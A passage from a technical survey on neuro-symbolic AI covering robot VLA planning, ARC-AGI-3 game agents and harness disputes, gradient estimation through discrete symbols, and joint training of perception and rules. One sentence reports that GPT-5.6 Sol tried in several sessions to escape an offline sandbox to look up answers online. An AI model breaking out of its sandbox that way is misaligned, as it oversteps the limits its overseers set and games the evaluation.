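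That last figure probably exaggerates the benefit of the plan. VLA-Adapter, the VLA inside the revised system, averaged 29.5% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points. One run at 0% and two at about 44% would produce these numbers. NS-VLA averaged 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. The plan may therefore have helped mainly by preventing failed training runs.

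With five recordings per task, NS-VLA scored 76.5% on LIBERO and 51.8% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 71.2% and 45.4% for VLA-Adapter. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for VLA-Adapter. The lead was 20 points both for simple picks and for tasks that combined picking and placing, so keeping the steps in order cannot fully explain it.

### Reasoning in words before moving

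A language model can also divide a task into steps and give them to a VLA as commands in words, without any formal rules. Duggan and colleagues note that such commands improved performance on long tasks in the original work on π0. Their own planner-guided VLA did worse than the end-to-end one, perhaps because the recordings contained too much variety for each command. Commands only help if the VLA can carry them out reliably.

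Duggan and colleagues also asked vision-language models to plan the Hanoi moves from the written rules and pictures of the start and goal. GPT-5 produced the shortest plan in 84% of cases and an invalid one in the rest, while two small open models never produced a valid plan. The researchers concluded that such models are not reliable planners. But GPT-5 dates from 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since matched classical planners on many written tasks. A current model could probably supply the right moves for four blocks, leaving motor control as the main problem.

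In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a task graph that is more flexible than NS-VLA's list. The graph shows which steps depend on which others, and a memory records which steps are complete. The system uses cameras to check each step's result. If a person sprays a board, for example, the system can register that this step is done and let the robot start wiping.

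So far, they have tested only how to direct the VLA to the right place, not the graph or the memory. Using π0.5, a successor to π0, they trained a robot to handle surgical instruments. With a ring drawn around the destination in the camera image, the robot completed all 25 trials. Without the ring, it completed 20 and put the instrument in the wrong container in the other five. But the instruction both times referred only to the "highlighted" container, so without the ring nothing showed which one was meant. Another version, which learned during training where to direct its attention, completed all 25 trials with "left" or "right" in the instruction and no ring.

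General reasoning models can now control robots too. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, reports that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of physical and spatial reasoning, higher than any other frontier model. In one demonstration, Argon controls a Spot robot as it learns to open a bin with a foot pedal and throw away soda cans. Argon first builds a simulation of the bin to practise in before moving the real robot. Like a PDDL model, the simulation predicts what each action will do, but it describes forces and moving parts instead of preconditions and effects.

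## Agents that write a symbolic model of an unfamiliar game

The household agents planned with an action model that people had supplied. ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can work out such a model by itself while it plays.

### Games without instructions

At each step, the agent receives a set of legal actions and a 64 by 64 grid in which each cell holds one of 16 colour numbers. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the games provide no list of objects, no rules, no stated goal and no reward for progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that people designed each of the 135 games by hand. The early levels of a game introduce single mechanisms, and later levels combine them.

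The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes, compared with a baseline from people playing for the first time. If the agent takes more actions than the baseline, its credit for the level is the square of the ratio of baseline actions to its own. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

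People can solve all the games, but most don't play very efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Only actions in the game count against an agent's score, so it can try out a thousand moves in a simulation without losing credit.

Developers can practise on 25 public games. ARC Prize itself tests the leading models on a semi-private set of games, and those scores are more informative.

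### Scores from March to November

The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the games came out. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

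The table's March and July scores come from Zeng and colleagues. The August scores come from 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the scores for the two models released in November from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
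| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results of December 4. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported it as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Scores are comparable only within a column. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses. But the models also improved on the standard harness, from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in September.

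ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models from the spring, helps explain the low early scores. These models could identify what an action had just changed but failed to turn this into a general rule. They also mistook a game for one from their training data, or completed a level without learning which actions had been right. In logical terms, the first failure is that the models had the ground atoms before and after a move but did not find the rule with variables that connects them.

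### From a grid to a program

Schema, a harness Zeng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, makes a language model look for such rules. The model has to write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what has happened in the game, and use it to plan. Zeng and colleagues divide the work into "state grounding", which turns the grid into objects, variables and relations, and "mechanism discovery", which finds how an action changes them. The model's weights do not change.

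Consider an invented game whose screen shows a blue square, a red square, grey lines, a green outline and a white bar. The loop might go like this:

1. **Decide what the objects are.** The grid is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model writes a parser, a short program that groups neighbouring cells of the same colour and returns, say, one blue square, one red square and some grey walls. This can go wrong, because two red squares that touch look like one rectangle.
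2. **Try some actions.** The first action moves the blue square up by one place. The white bar gets shorter with every action, so it may show how many moves are left.
3. **Write the mechanics.** In the first version of the program, the blue square moves one place in the chosen direction unless a wall is in the way.
4. **Test the program on past moves.** The program predicts the next grid for each of the twelve moves so far and gets eleven right. In the other one, the blue square moved into the red one, and the red one moved too. The model adds a rule for pushing.
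5. **Plan inside the program.** The model guesses that the red square belongs in the green outline. A search tries sequences of simulated moves until one gets it there.
6. **Act and compare.** The agent carries out the plan and checks each new grid against the prediction. If they differ, it stops and revises the rules, the list of objects or the guess about the goal.

The rule for pushing in direction d might be:

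pushed(x, d) ← red(x) ∧ next_to(blue_square, x, d) ∧ free_behind(x, d)

The program probably wouldn't contain this formula, but a Python function that loops over all red squares has the same effect. If the next level has five red squares, the function applies to all of them, as a first-order rule should.

The agent also chooses its own experiments, so it can push the red square against a wall and see that nothing moves. Learners that only receive recordings of successful actions, such as STRIPS-WM, have to guess which actions are impossible.

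The test on past moves is necessary but not sufficient. A program that stored the twelve grids and returned them in order would pass, but it could not predict the result of the thirteenth move. The rule "the blue square can push anything that isn't grey" also fits the history until the agent meets an object of another colour. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes an earlier agent of his that combined such testing with scheduled rounds of simplification. Simplifying the code helps against stored special cases, but the agent can decide between two equally simple rules only by making further moves.

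On the public games, Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game on which Schema scored below 80, with Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8 or with more reasoning for Sol, and kept the higher score. An agent equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game would average 80 on a single run but 90 under this rule, even if the second run used the same model and settings.

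### Letting the model choose its tools

Schema prescribes the steps of the loop, but the developer Jeremy Berman left them to Claude Opus 5, according to 凤凰网. He gave the model a programming environment, one command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far, and didn't ask it to write a parser, a simulator or a search. The model solved 24 of the 25 public games in a single attempt and scored 96.2%, at a total cost of $540.

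Opus 5 wrote 269 programs totaling almost 12,700 lines of code, starting from scratch in each game. It wrote parsers for all 25 games, search functions for 23 and working simulators for 9. Writing programs first took less work than reasoning through every move, because a function, once written, can run thousands of times.

Rodionov had asked which parts of his own earlier agent mattered, since it combined an executable model, simplification and exact replay of past moves, and its score could not separate their effects. Opus 5 did well with a full simulator in only 9 games, so a complete executable model is often unnecessary. The search functions probably contained some of the rules, though, since a search needs at least a rough prediction of what each move does.

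Another harness with files and scripts supports the same conclusion. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% on the public games with Opus 5. The model wrote 734 scripts in the process. The harness keeps the history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. In the research behind the harness, this approach achieved similar scores to specialised harnesses, including Schema, with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens.

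A prescribed loop may still help a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema but 73.7% with Berman's setup, where it took about three times as many actions as Opus 5. The reruns account for part of the difference in Sol's scores, and perhaps much of it. In 7 of 25 sessions, Sol also tried to get out of Berman's sandbox, which had no internet connection, to look for answers online, while Opus 5 never did.

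### Astra's shorthand

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with the mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning its actions. The official harness has no tools, so Astra could not run these rules as a program and wrote them down instead.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces a note, posted by ARC Prize, that Astra wrote in a game called s5i5. It began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". ARC Prize explains that the note records the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms. If 14 stands for one of the mechanisms, then "14=1" is a ground atom, or length(m14, 1) in standard notation. Astra also noted which control carried out which operation.

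This line contains only facts about particular objects. The evidence for general rules is ARC Prize's description of the notes and the quality of Astra's play. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be very hard to do by trial and error. On the standard harness, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because Astra finished games in fewer actions and so needed fewer requests.

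However, the rules that a model writes down may not determine its moves. There is less doubt when the plan comes from a search through an executable program, because changing the program then changes the plan. One could test whether Astra's notes determine its moves by altering a rule in them, for example by reversing two controls, and seeing whether its next moves change accordingly.

Marcus wrote on the day of the release that he found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He called his comments very tentative. He considers the key question to be how robust this ability is. He expects the best results where answers can be verified and many problems in open-ended, real-world tasks. He also regretted that outsiders know little about how the system works.

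Astra supports Marcus's view that explicit models of the world are useful, but it offers less support for his 2020 argument that robust AI needs hybrid systems. Schema is a hybrid in the usual sense, because a Python interpreter applies the rules. On the standard harness, Astra apparently wrote and applied its rules without any separate program. It is unknown whether something inside the network works like an interpreter.

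### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI blamed the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol in July partly on ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Since each cell takes at least one character, at most 42 grids fit within that limit.

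OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and it replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation before continuing. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Together with the other experiments, this gives four results for one model on the same 25 games:

| Harness | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
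| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Berman's, with files and code | 73.7% |
| Schema, with a prescribed loop and some reruns | 95.35% |

The reasoning settings differed slightly, but not enough to explain a range this wide.

ARC Prize chose a simple harness because it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. OpenAI acknowledges these reasons but argues that the official score underestimates the performance users get, because its models are trained to keep their reasoning and its products let them do so.

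Constantin takes the size of the gap as evidence that much of Astra's success is due to the software around it. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the provider adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard harness. This result also complicates OpenAI's explanation, because a model that does little reasoning has little reasoning to preserve. The fuller record of past moves may therefore be just as important.

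The harnesses also differ in what they contribute. Retained reasoning and compaction give the model no guidance on how to play, only a memory, which a person would also need to play well. Schema adds a method of investigation that people devised, so they deserve part of the credit for its success. Berman's harness falls in between because it provides a computer but leaves the method to the model. All of these count on the functional reading of the four requirements, but the plainer harnesses are more informative about what the network itself has learned.

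### Rules in files

The best-known models run on their makers' servers. ARC Prize also holds a competition for agents that anyone can download. Its rules, set out in *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, forbid internet access during the evaluation and require winners to publish their code and methods.

Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came second. Tufa Labs had already won a milestone prize in June with The Duck, an agent that plays by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize.

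Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, explains how one of the strongest entries learns a game. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which does not decide the prizes. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis, and writes the outcome to its files. They contain:

- rules that it has confirmed
- hypotheses that it has ruled out
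- scripts that it can use again

When the conversation gets too long for the model, the agent starts a new one and reads the files. Recording the failed hypotheses saves actions, because otherwise the agent might test the same wrong idea again after forgetting the first attempt.

All learning during a game happens in these files and in the current conversation. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, and the agent has no learned policy for exploring. Reinforcement learning played a part before the games. One of the selected submissions switches after six hours to weights that Frieder had trained on recordings of agents working in the same software.

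The agent runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters, and had nine hours on a single graphics card. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 350 gigabytes. Frieder removed some of its components and stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter. He attributes the result to the combination of many such choices.

In June, a successful entry could still depend on hand-written rules about the screen. The team Reki used Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model, to describe what had changed and plan the next one to four actions. Fixed rules directed exploratory clicks towards small shapes in rare colours that looked like buttons, and stopped the agent from clicking on a type of object that never reacted. These rules save actions, but they rely on human knowledge about which objects matter, which Frieder's agents have to find out by experiment.

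Agents seem to gain little in a new game from what they learned in earlier ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested this by having the model Kimi K3.1 Pro play a series of games with several kinds of memory. One agent could keep what it had stored from earlier games, while a copy had its memory wiped. The stored material brought no measurable saving during the series or on later tests. Each method played the series only once, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, people who have learned to push blocks in one game usually try it in another, and an ideal learner would carry over at least such general ideas.

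### Exact grids and a world that waits

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence so far that a deep network can find the entities and rules of an unfamiliar world and act on them in a closed loop. The earlier systems for learning action models all needed more help, such as ready-made skills or a complete graph of states. The agents in ARC-AGI-3 receive numbers and a few unexplained actions, and they revise their rules when a prediction fails. But they rely on enormous prior training, which probably includes thousands of descriptions of games with walls, keys and doors.

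The games require perception, but their visual input is unusually clean. A grid doesn't come with a list of objects, so the agent must decide which cells belong together and which of them matter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning. But every cell has exactly one of 16 values, with no shadows, blur or bad light, so the agent never has to judge whether a cell is red.

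This precision makes it very useful to test a program on past moves. If the program predicts every cell of the grid, one wrong cell shows that a rule or the parser needs correcting. A robot with a camera cannot use such a strict test. Even a detector that gets 98% of ground atoms right seldom describes a ten-block scene without error, so a correct rule would appear to fail in most scenes. The robot would have to tolerate some mismatches, and the more it tolerates, the more wrong rules pass the test.

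The games are also turn-based. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so it can spend ten minutes writing a simulator between moves. A robot doesn't have that much time when a block slips from its gripper, because the block lands in a fraction of a second. An agent like Frieder's could still help a robot by working out the rules while the arm is at rest, but a faster system would have to control the arm.

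## Training perception, inference and action together

The agents that play ARC-AGI-3 store what they learn in files, and their networks' weights stay fixed during a game. In joint training, experience changes the weights of every part of the system. Suppose a robot tries to lift block B while block A is still on top of it, and the episode ends with a reward of 0. Training would have to use that single number to help correct the network that finds the blocks, the detector for on(x, y), the rule for when a block may be lifted, and the policy that moves the arm.

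Calculus divides the correction among the parts. If w is a weight in the detector, v the truth value of on(A, B), π the probability of the chosen action and J the expected reward, then

dJ/dw = dJ/dπ · dπ/dv · dv/dw

If one of these factors is 0, the detector learns nothing from the failure. A factor is 0 when the system makes a discrete choice, such as rounding a truth value. A robot that reasons about blocks has to decide how many blocks there are, which of them was A a second ago, whether on(A, B) is true, which rule to apply and which block to grasp.

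### Gradients through a hard choice

In a scene where block A is on block B, the detector gives the atom on(A, B) a probability p. The system then picks a hard truth value z, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If z is 1, the arm removes A first and earns a reward of 1. If z is 0, the arm reaches for the covered block and earns nothing. The expected reward is therefore p, and its derivative with respect to p is 1.

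With one atom, a system can find this derivative by trying both truth values. A ten-block scene has far too many combinations to try, so the system has to estimate the derivative. Two common methods need a differentiable formula f that predicts the reward from z. Suppose the formula multiplies two conditions that both contain on(A, B), so that f(z) = z · z = z². The formula is correct for both truth values, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0.

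Soft relaxation, which Logic Tensor Networks and differentiable ILP also use, skips the choice and puts p into the formula:

estimate = f′(p) = 2p

This gives 0.6 at p = 0.3 and 1.8 at p = 0.9, instead of 1. The estimate has no variance, but it is biased, and the bias can even produce a nonzero derivative where the true one is 0. For example, "A is on B or A is not on B" is always true, so its derivative should be 0. Soft disjunction gives it the value 1 − p(1 − p), whose slope at p = 0.3 is −0.4, so training on this sentence would lower on(A, B).

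Moving p closer to 0 or 1 brings the formula's value, p², closer to the true expected reward, p, but weakens the gradient that reaches the detector. Suppose the detector computes a score s and sets p = 1/(1 + exp(−s/τ)), where τ is the temperature. For s = 1, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises p from 0.73 to 0.99995 and cuts the derivative dp/ds from 0.20 to 0.0005.

The straight-through trick uses the hard value z to compute the reward, but treats z as if it were p when computing the gradient:

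estimate = f′(z) = 2z

The estimate is 2 if z is 1 and 0 if z is 0. Its average at p = 0.3 is again 0.6, so in this example it has the same bias as soft relaxation, plus some variance. The advantage is that the rest of the system works with definite truth values during training, as it will afterwards.

A score-function estimate needs no formula, only the reward R that the robot received:

estimate = R · d log P(z)/dp

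This equals R/p if z is 1 and −R/(1 − p) if z is 0. On average it is exactly right, but its variance is high. Subtracting a baseline from R, such as the average reward, lowers the variance without changing the average. The table compares the methods at p = 0.3, where the correct value is 1:

| Method | Estimate if z = 1 | Estimate if z = 0 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft relaxation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
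| Straight-through | 2.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Score function | 3.33 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Score function, baseline 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

More choices make the noise much worse. If a reward requires 20 correct atoms and the system picks each correctly with probability 0.8, only 1.2% of episodes end in a reward.

A real robot also has no differentiable model of the world, because an attempt to lift a block either succeeds or fails. Systems therefore often use soft relaxation to train perception and rules, and score-function estimates to train actions.

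### Perception and rules without action

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) combined both kinds of estimate in an early system for answering questions about pictures. It trained one network to describe objects and another to translate each question into a small program. For "What's the color of the cylinder?", the program finds the cylinder and reports its colour. The program calculates with probabilities, and this soft relaxation lets training adjust the visual concepts using errors in the answer. The choice of program is discrete, so the translating network learned from score-function estimates, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

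Joint training worked only with a curriculum. It started with questions about single objects in scenes of at most three, then added relations, harder questions and more crowded scenes. When Mao and colleagues started with crowded scenes, the visual network did no better than guessing, even on the simplest questions. When they started with complex questions, joint training did not converge. At the third stage, they temporarily froze perception and searched all possible programs for those that gave the right answer. This replaced the noisy gradient estimate with an exact gradient.

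With the curriculum, the system correctly answered 98.9% of the questions in CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes with simple solids, after training on less than a tenth of the images. The best of the other systems scored 68.4% with a tenth of the images. But people had supplied the program operations, the list of concept words and a detector trained on 4,000 images with labelled boxes, and the system never had to act.

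The Apperception Engine learns without gradients. In *Making sense of raw input*, Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) expressed a small neural network with binary weights as a logic program. A SAT solver, the kind of program that Bonet and Geffner used to find action models, then searched for the network's weights and a set of first-order rules at the same time. This kind of search can handle discrete choices. The rules can also help interpret an image. If a handwritten digit could be a 0 or a 2, the engine chooses the reading that fits a simple rule for the whole sequence.

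The hardest test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks. The engine received noisy black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, together with the player's actions. For three of ten recordings, it found rules that predicted all the remaining steps correctly. One of the three sets of rules was correct for every Sokoban map, whatever its size and number of blocks. That set included predicates the engine had invented for a block being pushed in each of the four directions.

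A shorter version, *Making Sense of Raw Input (Extended Abstract)* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2022), explains why the rules had to be perfect. A model that predicts each step with 99% accuracy becomes unreliable in long plans. If the errors are independent, it gets 100 steps in a row right only 37% of the time.

Evans and colleagues also trained a neural network with a soft relaxation of discrete states, lowering the temperature during training. It learned a roughly symbolic description of the board but never became fully accurate, even with many more recordings. Its performance also depended heavily on the random starting weights.

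People specified the size of the grid squares and the number of object types for the engine. The engine explained the actions in the recordings but did not choose any. A planner could use its rules to choose actions, so the search is probably the greater obstacle, because it would be far larger for photographs.

### Rewards that correct perception

INSIGHT, the system from *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, chooses actions in Atari games, and its perception keeps learning as it plays. Before play, two pre-trained vision models label the objects in about 10,000 frames of each game, and a small network learns to predict the objects' coordinates.

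The policy consists of equations that turn these coordinates into action probabilities, using sums, products, squares and cubes. Each coordinate belongs to one particular object in one particular frame. The policy therefore has no quantifiers or variables that range over objects, and an equation about one shark does not automatically apply to another. The INSIGHT researchers acknowledge that the equations cannot express some logical operations. The system thus combines perception and action without first-order inference.

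INSIGHT had a higher average score than a neural agent of the same design in seven of nine games, though often by little. In the main comparison of five games, freezing the perception network during play lowered the score in every one. The researchers also measured the error in the coordinates of the objects that the policy used, here as a percentage of the screen:

| Game | Perception frozen | Full system | Equations trained directly on rewards |
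|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| BeamRider | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Enduro | 12.2 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| Space Invaders | 11.1 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| Freeway | 18.7 | 14.8 | 16.4 |

In the full system, a neural policy plays the game and learns from the rewards, and the equations imitate it. Both the neural policy and the equations train the perception network. The last column shows the error without the neural policy, when the rewards could reach perception only through the equations. In three of the five games, this error was no lower than with frozen perception. Rewards improved perception in INSIGHT, but much of the improvement seems to have come through the neural policy, which bypasses the symbols.

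The improvement was also selective. Averaged over all objects, the full system's error was slightly higher than the frozen version's in three of the five games. A network tuned by one task's rewards may therefore get worse at locating objects that matter in another task.

Researchers have avoided fully joint training for agents whose policies contain variables. Shindo and colleagues trained GRAIL's predicates before its full policy, because the predicates and the rules each depend on the other being right. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses first-order rules to guide reinforcement learning, but assumes it is given a function that turns each state into ground atoms.

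### Planning errors that correct perception

A planner can also correct perception if its model of the world is differentiable. Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning*, built such a planner for the blocks world. A network turns a picture of the start and a picture of the goal into tables of soft truth values for on(x, y). Each planned move then changes the table:

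on′(x, y) = (1 − m(x)) · on(x, y) + g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) is the degree to which the plan moves x onto y, reduced if either block is not clear, and m(x) is the sum of g(x, y) over all destinations y. If on(A, B) is 0.9 and nothing else could be on B, then clear(B) is 0.1. A plan that moves B directly to the table therefore moves it only to degree 0.1, and the final state does not match the goal.

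Gradient descent can reduce this mismatch by changing the plan so that A moves first. It can also lower the value of on(A, B), which makes B appear clear without moving A. Wei and AbdAlmageed discourage this second change with a penalty for departing from the network's first reading of the pictures.

On 100 problems with clear pictures, the system found a valid plan every time, whether or not planning could adjust perception. On 100 problems with blurred pictures, letting planning adjust perception raised the number of valid plans from 59 to 83. A program checked the plans under the true rules, so the gain cannot come from changes in perception that only made invalid plans look valid. This is the most direct evidence that a planning error can improve perception through first-order rules. But people wrote the rules, and the training did not include control of the robot arm.

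*XLOG* (2026) describes a system that also learns rules. Its rule search and perception form one differentiable system, which learned a perceptual predicate only from errors in the conclusions. On one event-recognition benchmark, this predicate replaced hand-set geometry without loss, though not in every test. A learned rule for recognising meetings scored zero on new data after the researchers prevented leaks between training and test data. The system does not act, and neither does NEUPRO, the safety checker by Ye and colleagues.

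### Does separate training fix the wrong symbols?

Supporters of joint training argue that separate training fixes the symbols before the task can correct them. A simulated city provides a direct comparison. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LogiCity*, let first-order rules govern its cars and pedestrians, for example:

stop(x) ← close(x, y) ∧ ambulance(y)

In one task, a system receives an image of the city and predicts whether each car or pedestrian will stop or move at slow, normal or fast speed. In separate training, the perception and reasoning networks learned from correct labels for the ground atoms and actions. In joint training, both learned from the action labels alone. The ranges cover two kinds of reasoning network, each trained in two ways:

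| Training | Accuracy, easy rules | Accuracy, hard rules |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 51–61% | 41–49% |
| Joint | 83–87% | 65–72% |

Joint training did much better with fewer labels. LogiCity attributes this to the separately trained systems being more sensitive to perception errors. A reasoner trained to account for such errors might narrow the gap without joint training.

They nevertheless consider the separate setting more important, because it requires the atoms to have their intended meanings. The jointly trained networks may have learned reasoning shortcuts, which the accuracy of the predicted actions would not reveal. With the hard rules, these networks recognised at least 99% of the stops but only 27 to 52% of the much rarer cases in which something moved fast.

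LogiCity has no task that combines images with long sequences of actions. The image task covers a single step and supplies each car's or pedestrian's position, size, direction and priority. A second task requires long sequences of actions but supplies the true ground atoms instead of images. Even with these atoms, the best learner completed only 29% of trips under the hard rules, so perfect perception would not have been enough to solve the task.

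The blocks-world experiment also limits the argument for joint training, because planning improved perception only when the pictures were blurred. An accurate detector makes few errors that training on the task could correct.

### Prompting instead of training

Large pre-trained models might provide such a detector. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that they can replace much of the training for individual tasks. One prompts the model to report the symbols, and an ordinary program reasons about them. Stein and colleagues compared this approach with Scallop, which trains its perception through the program:

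| Task | Scallop | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Family relations in a text | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| CLEVR questions | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Leaf species | 81.1% | 50.9% |

Prompting scored higher on two of the five tasks. One was CLEVR, where the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner had already reached 98.9% in 2019, although with different help, which makes the result less impressive. But larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and all the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so today's models would probably score higher.

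Some of Scallop's correct answers also came from wrong symbols. Its leaf program classifies a leaf by its edge, shape and texture. Stein and colleagues asked ten people to judge Scallop's descriptions of leaves that it had classified correctly and a prompted Gemini model had not. The people rejected its description of the edge in 59% of cases and of the shape in 60%, though they often disagreed with one another. Scallop's digit reader also became less accurate than the prompted models when enough noise was added to the images, although the digits were still easy to read.

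None of the five tasks involves action, and robots may need predicates that general-purpose models classify poorly. UniPred's classifiers, trained on the robot's own data, led to far more working plans than GPT-4o's classifications. This result supports training on the task's own data, but not necessarily joint training, because the robot's skills were supplied separately.

Stein and colleagues think the main remaining problem is deciding which symbols and which program a task needs. In their experiments, people supplied both. The best agents in ARC-AGI-3 now work out both by themselves, though only for exact grids.

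### Doing without explicit rules

Stein and colleagues tested the more radical view that a large enough network needs no explicit rules. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions about families and CLEVR scenes, either by reasoning in words or by reporting symbols to a program. As the questions became more complex, accuracy stayed high with the program, while reasoning in words fell behind.

Stronger models have weakened this evidence. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, found valid plans for 97.8% of 600 small blocks-world problems from written descriptions, without a separate planner. Wei and AbdAlmageed's system, which uses hand-written rules, solved 99.3% from images. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved problems with hundreds of blocks. Very long proofs are still an exception, since GPT-5.5 became unreliable on the deepest Prolog problems, which an ordinary interpreter solves easily.

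Learning rules from examples used to be another weakness. In a text version of the LogiCity task, given the true atoms and five worked examples, GPT-4 predicted 39.6% of the actions correctly and the newer GPT-4o 59.0%. People scored 81.2%, but they had read more examples. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 by playing them. Its success shows that a system can learn and use rules without a built-in logic module. It does not show that a system can do so without explicit rules, because Astra wrote such rules in its notes.
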